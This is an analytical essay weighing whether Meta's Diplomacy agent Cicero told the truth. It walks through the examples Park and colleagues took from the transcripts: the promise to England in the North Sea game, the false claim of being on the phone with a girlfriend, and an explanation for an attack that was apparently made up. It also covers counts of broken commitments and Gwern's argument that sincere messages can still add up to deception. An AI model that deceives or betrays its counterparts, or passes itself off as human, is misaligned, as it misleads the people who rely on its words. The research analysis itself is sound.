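No published experiment shows that honesty helped Cicero win. Dinan said the team never tested a version without intents on people, because it would probably have frustrated them and been recognizable as an AI. In simulated games against six programs that imitated human players, removing the intents and all the filters raised Cicero's average score from 32.0% to 35.5%. This is weak evidence against honesty, because those opponents responded mainly to how many messages they received, regardless of content, and Cicero sends more when nothing filters them. The league results show that an agent can do well while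 mostly saying what it plans, a more modest finding than Goff's.

There is less evidence that the team valued honesty for its own sake. Goff called honesty "an ethical consideration that underpinned the whole project", but he was talking about how the team dealt with the Diplomacy community. The team had decided, for example, not to have a human pose as Cicero in the chat after games. The supplement's discussion of manipulation warns that someone could use similar technology to defraud people. It recommends research on detecting machine-written text and on requiring bots to identify themselves, but does not offer Cicero's sincerity as a safeguard. In the main paper, Bakhtin and colleagues write that basing messages on the planned move "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate", which is consistent with both motives.

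Some of the team may well have cared about honesty in itself, but they gave mainly strategic reasons, which can stop applying. Lerer's objection to deception, for example, would not hold for a planner that could estimate how much each lie would hurt it. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that modelling long-term relationships might let Cicero use dialogue "more strategically". A better player could then break fewer promises, or it could choose its lies more carefully.

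## Whether Cicero's games bore out the claim

Lewis's statement is about what Cicero planned when it wrote a message, but Cicero's opponents and critics could see only its messages and moves. Vice wrote that Cicero "does not lie". Park and colleagues then searched the transcripts Meta had released, found "numerous examples of deception" and called Cicero "an expert liar".

Park and colleagues made their case against Cicero in a 2023 preprint, and the journal *Patterns* published their survey in May 2024. They paraphrased Lewis as ruling out attacks on allies, so some of their examples are evidence against the paraphrase but not against what Lewis wrote.

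### The examples from the transcripts

The most serious example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero and Germany agreed to invade the North Sea. Cicero then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that England thought it had French support, and that France and Germany were ready to attack. Cicero won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

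Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it made its promise to England after planning the betrayal with Germany. If they are right, the promise was insincere when Cicero made it, and the example contradicts Lewis's claim.

The order of the messages makes their reading plausible but doesn't prove it. Because Cicero replanned after every message, it could have switched to supporting England, promised that support sincerely, and then switched back. The machine handling the conversation with England could also have been using an outdated plan. Or the language model may have contradicted the plan by mistake, and the filter may have missed it. That mistake would still be a counterexample to Lewis's "all its messages", but it wouldn't be a planned deception. The remark to Germany sounds like scheming, but the language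 model could read all of Cicero's conversations and may just have been describing what it had told England. Whichever happened, England believed something false, and Cicero stood to gain from that belief and didn't correct it.

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of military units and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England. This looks like a changed plan, consistent with Lewis's "sometimes it changes its mind", because nothing in the example shows that Cicero was already planning the attack when it made the agreement.

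In another example, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked the human playing Russia despite their non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered, "To be honest, I thought you would take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then attack Austria. Lewis's statement allows for the attack, but the explanation is harder to defend. The language model never received the planner's reasons, so it could only write something that sounded plausible. The explanation may have been right by luck, since the planner does predict other players' attacks. In their supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the model had little ability to explain the reasoning behind a complex set of moves, and they trained a filter to catch bad justifications.

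The last example is a false statement Cicero made about itself. A technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making the player trust it as a fellow human. Cicero was more likely imitating the small talk in its training data, which the team had tried to block. The reply was still false, but Lewis's sentence doesn't cover it, because a message about a phone call doesn't correspond to any planned move, sincere or otherwise.

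### What would settle the North Sea case

The best evidence would be the intent Cicero was working from when it wrote to England. The promise was sincere if that intent included an order to support England in the North Sea, but if it included an order to help Germany take the North Sea, the promise was insincere and Park and colleagues are right on the main point. The intents before and after that message would help show whether Cicero followed one plan throughout or switched twice.

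It is unclear whether those records are public. ALLAN-DIP's *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, an adapted copy of the code Meta released, includes data and visualizations for the games Cicero played. Its documentation doesn't mention intents. According to the documentation, the files include only conversations with players who agreed to their release. In the disputed cases, a message from a third player might have changed Cicero's plan, and that message would be missing if the player had refused.

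Park and colleagues based their argument on the messages and didn't check them against logged intents. The code and trained models are available, so researchers could also run Cicero in new games and save the intent behind each message. This would show how often Cicero promises one thing while planning another, though it wouldn't settle what happened in the North Sea.

The team's best-known answer to the charge of lying is Goff's account in the MetaAI_Official thread, which predates the survey and included no logs or counts. It is unclear whether Lewis or Meta later replied directly to Park and colleagues. Lewis helped with a later study of Cicero's honesty, whose acknowledgements credit him with "valuable insights into Cicero's communication", but this does not show whether he accepted its conclusions.

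### How often Cicero broke its word

In that study, *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues counted broken promises instead of looking for striking cases. They ran 24 games, each with two to four humans and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Humans filled 69 seats and Cicero 99. Players had ten minutes to talk each turn, twice as long as in the 2022 league, and the humans knew they were facing a computer.

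To compare words with moves, the team trained a program to translate messages into a structured notation called Abstract Meaning Representation. If Germany agrees to move its fleet to Sweden, the program should extract that order. The player breaks a commitment if

a ∉ F

where a is the promised move and F is the set of orders the player finally enters. To measure persuasion, the team also needed to know what players had planned before they talked. Humans entered their planned moves at the start of each turn, and for Cicero the team used its logged intents. One player persuades another if the second player makes a suggested move that was not in their original plan.

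| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Successful persuasion attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that Cicero was less deceptive and less persuasive than the humans. The result for persuasion is fairly clear. The result for deception depends on whether one counts per message or per seat, because Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat, compared with about 107 for a human. Per seat, the detection program found about 1.3 broken commitments by Cicero and 1.4 by a human, which is hardly a difference.

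The detector was also unreliable. In a sample of about 4,800 messages, experts judged 28 to be deceptive. The detector found 20 of them and wrongly flagged 19 others. If false alarms were equally common for humans and Cicero, removing them would widen the gap per message, but the errors may not have been evenly distributed. The detector handled conditional promises poorly. When a player promised to do something "if Serbia gets dislodged", it extracted a move to Serbia. It also missed false offers of alliance, because it looked only for specific moves.

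More importantly, these figures don't show whether Cicero's messages were sincere. The team counted an unannounced change of plan as deception because it leaves the other player with a false belief. That choice is reasonable, but it groups behavior Lewis allowed for with behavior he ruled out. The team had logged 2,632 of Cicero's intents, which could have helped separate the two, but it judged promises against the final orders. The logged intents are also too few to give a separate record for each of Cicero's roughly 20,000 messages.

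The players' impressions are weak evidence of how honest Cicero was. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans, but they were poor at spotting lies. Humans labelled 45 of their messages to each other as deliberate lies, and the recipients caught only five.

Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, quotes Jonathan May, one of the researchers, calling Cicero's talk "garbage" that is "not reflective of what it's actually doing". Taken literally, this would contradict Lewis. But the low rate of detected broken promises suggests that May meant something vaguer, such as that the talk was incoherent or generic. Many messages in Diplomacy contain no promise to break. When the team annotated 8,878 utterances from earlier human games, about half mentioned no intended move.

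Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its messages seem to have contributed little. The team also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven players could send messages. Some sent normal messages, some sent only messages about moves, and others sent random messages from old games. The most useful messages gained a player about 0.2 supply centers (the territories that decide the game) over random ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8. These games show only that Cicero doesn't need to talk well to beat copies of itself, since humans might have reacted very differently to random messages. Still, they are consistent with its results against people. Cicero beat them easily, though it persuaded them only half as often as they persuaded each other.

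The study is compatible with Park and colleagues' examples. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in the 2022 league. If the detector had flagged them at the same rate as Cicero's later messages to humans, it would have found about 40 broken commitments, or one per game. Even if half were false alarms, the transcripts would still contain plenty of examples. Park and colleagues show that Cicero could mislead people badly, but they don't report how often it did so or compare it with human players. "Expert liar" is therefore too strong. The later figures suggest that Cicero was a strong tactician that broke promises about as often per game as people did and was worse at persuasion.

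### Whether honest parts can make a deceptive whole

Soon after Cicero's release, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that looking for insincere messages misses the problem, because honesty is "a system-level property, not a part-level property". Suppose Cicero can choose between two plans, either of which it would describe truthfully, and one tends to leave a neighbour exposed a few turns later. If training rewards whatever leads to wins, it could make Cicero choose that plan more often because of the betrayal it makes possible, without Cicero ever representing the betrayal as a goal. Cicero's messages would then all be sincere, even though the plan was favoured because it left the neighbour open to betrayal.

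Gwern compared this to human self-deception, in which people promise more convincingly because they don't foresee their own temptation. The argument depends only on a connection in training between what Cicero says and what it later gains, not on a hidden part of the program that plots.

Cicero's messages mostly lacked that connection. The language model learned only by imitation, although Gwern described Cicero as trained end to end. The planner practised without conversations, which Bakhtin and colleagues judged extremely computationally demanding to simulate, so it could never learn that a particular promise makes a later attack more profitable.

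A weaker version of the argument holds. The planner could learn from moves alone that a position with an exposed neighbour is valuable. Bakhtin and colleagues also kept its practice games close to human play, and point out that the moves in human games already reflect the conversations behind them. Those moves would include attacks on players who had trusted someone. Because Cicero suggested whichever plausible move was best for itself, it could sincerely propose a truce that left its neighbour's border empty, then attack when it had the chance.

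Nobody has shown how often this happened. A test could compare the moves Cicero suggested with equally plausible alternatives, to see whether its suggestions more often left the other player open to a later attack by Cicero. Without such a test, Gwern's argument is a good reason not to assume that a player who sends sincere messages is trustworthy, but it isn't evidence that Cicero had learned to set traps.

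### Playing as a human

The researchers also chose not to tell Cicero's league opponents that they were playing a bot. One reason was the risk that players would single the bot out. Bakhtin and colleagues add in the supplement that they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a human when they had warned nobody. They told the participants afterwards, asked permission to publish their conversations, and offered them ways to contact the team.

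The later games give some support to the worry that players would treat a known bot differently. Humans labelled about 5% of their messages to Cicero as deliberate lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to each other. But Cicero still won most of those games, so disclosure would not necessarily have ruined its results. The later games are an imperfect comparison with the 2022 games, because each included several copies of Cicero and the 2022 games had only one.

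Wanting to see whether Cicero could pass as human is a circular defense, since testing whether people can be fooled necessarily risks fooling them. The test's result was also fragile. Only one league player is known to have suspected a bot, in a chat after a game, but when Wongkamjan and colleagues told players to expect a computer, those players became fairly good at spotting it. On a scale where 1 means perfect identification, they averaged 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end.

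The concealment is easier to defend because players were told afterwards and asked for their consent, and only a board game was at stake. But they couldn't refuse beforehand, and the general notice on the website didn't specify which games included a bot. The excuse about the girlfriend worked only because of the concealment. Park and colleagues recommend laws requiring AI systems to identify themselves, which would have prevented this kind of deception without changing how Cicero planned its moves.

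### Agents without an explicit plan

Cicero's intents at least make it possible to ask whether a promise was sincere. This is harder with general-purpose language models, which usually write their messages without a separate planner. Miceli-Barone and colleagues and Abdulhai and colleagues could still measure deception in their bargaining experiments because they knew the private facts, such as a buyer's price limit or the features of a house. But when a promise is about a future move, there may be no fact to check it against until the move comes.

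Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this only partly resembles Cicero's use of an intent, because nothing ties a language model's next move to its written reasoning the way Cicero's moves were tied to its intent. Park and colleagues also describe experiments in which models gave false accounts of their reasons. In one, a model explained at length why it suspected someone of a crime, but measurements showed that it had picked the suspect by race.

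Another approach judges the offer instead of the speaker. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a method for Diplomacy that translates a proposal into formal logic and uses Cicero's estimates of how good a position is to check whether the offer is "too good to be true". Those estimates don't depend on messages, so persuasive wording can't affect them. The method needs no access to anyone's plans, and would work on a human or a language model. It can warn a player to be careful, but it can't show what the other side intends, because lies and sincere offers can both be generous or modest.
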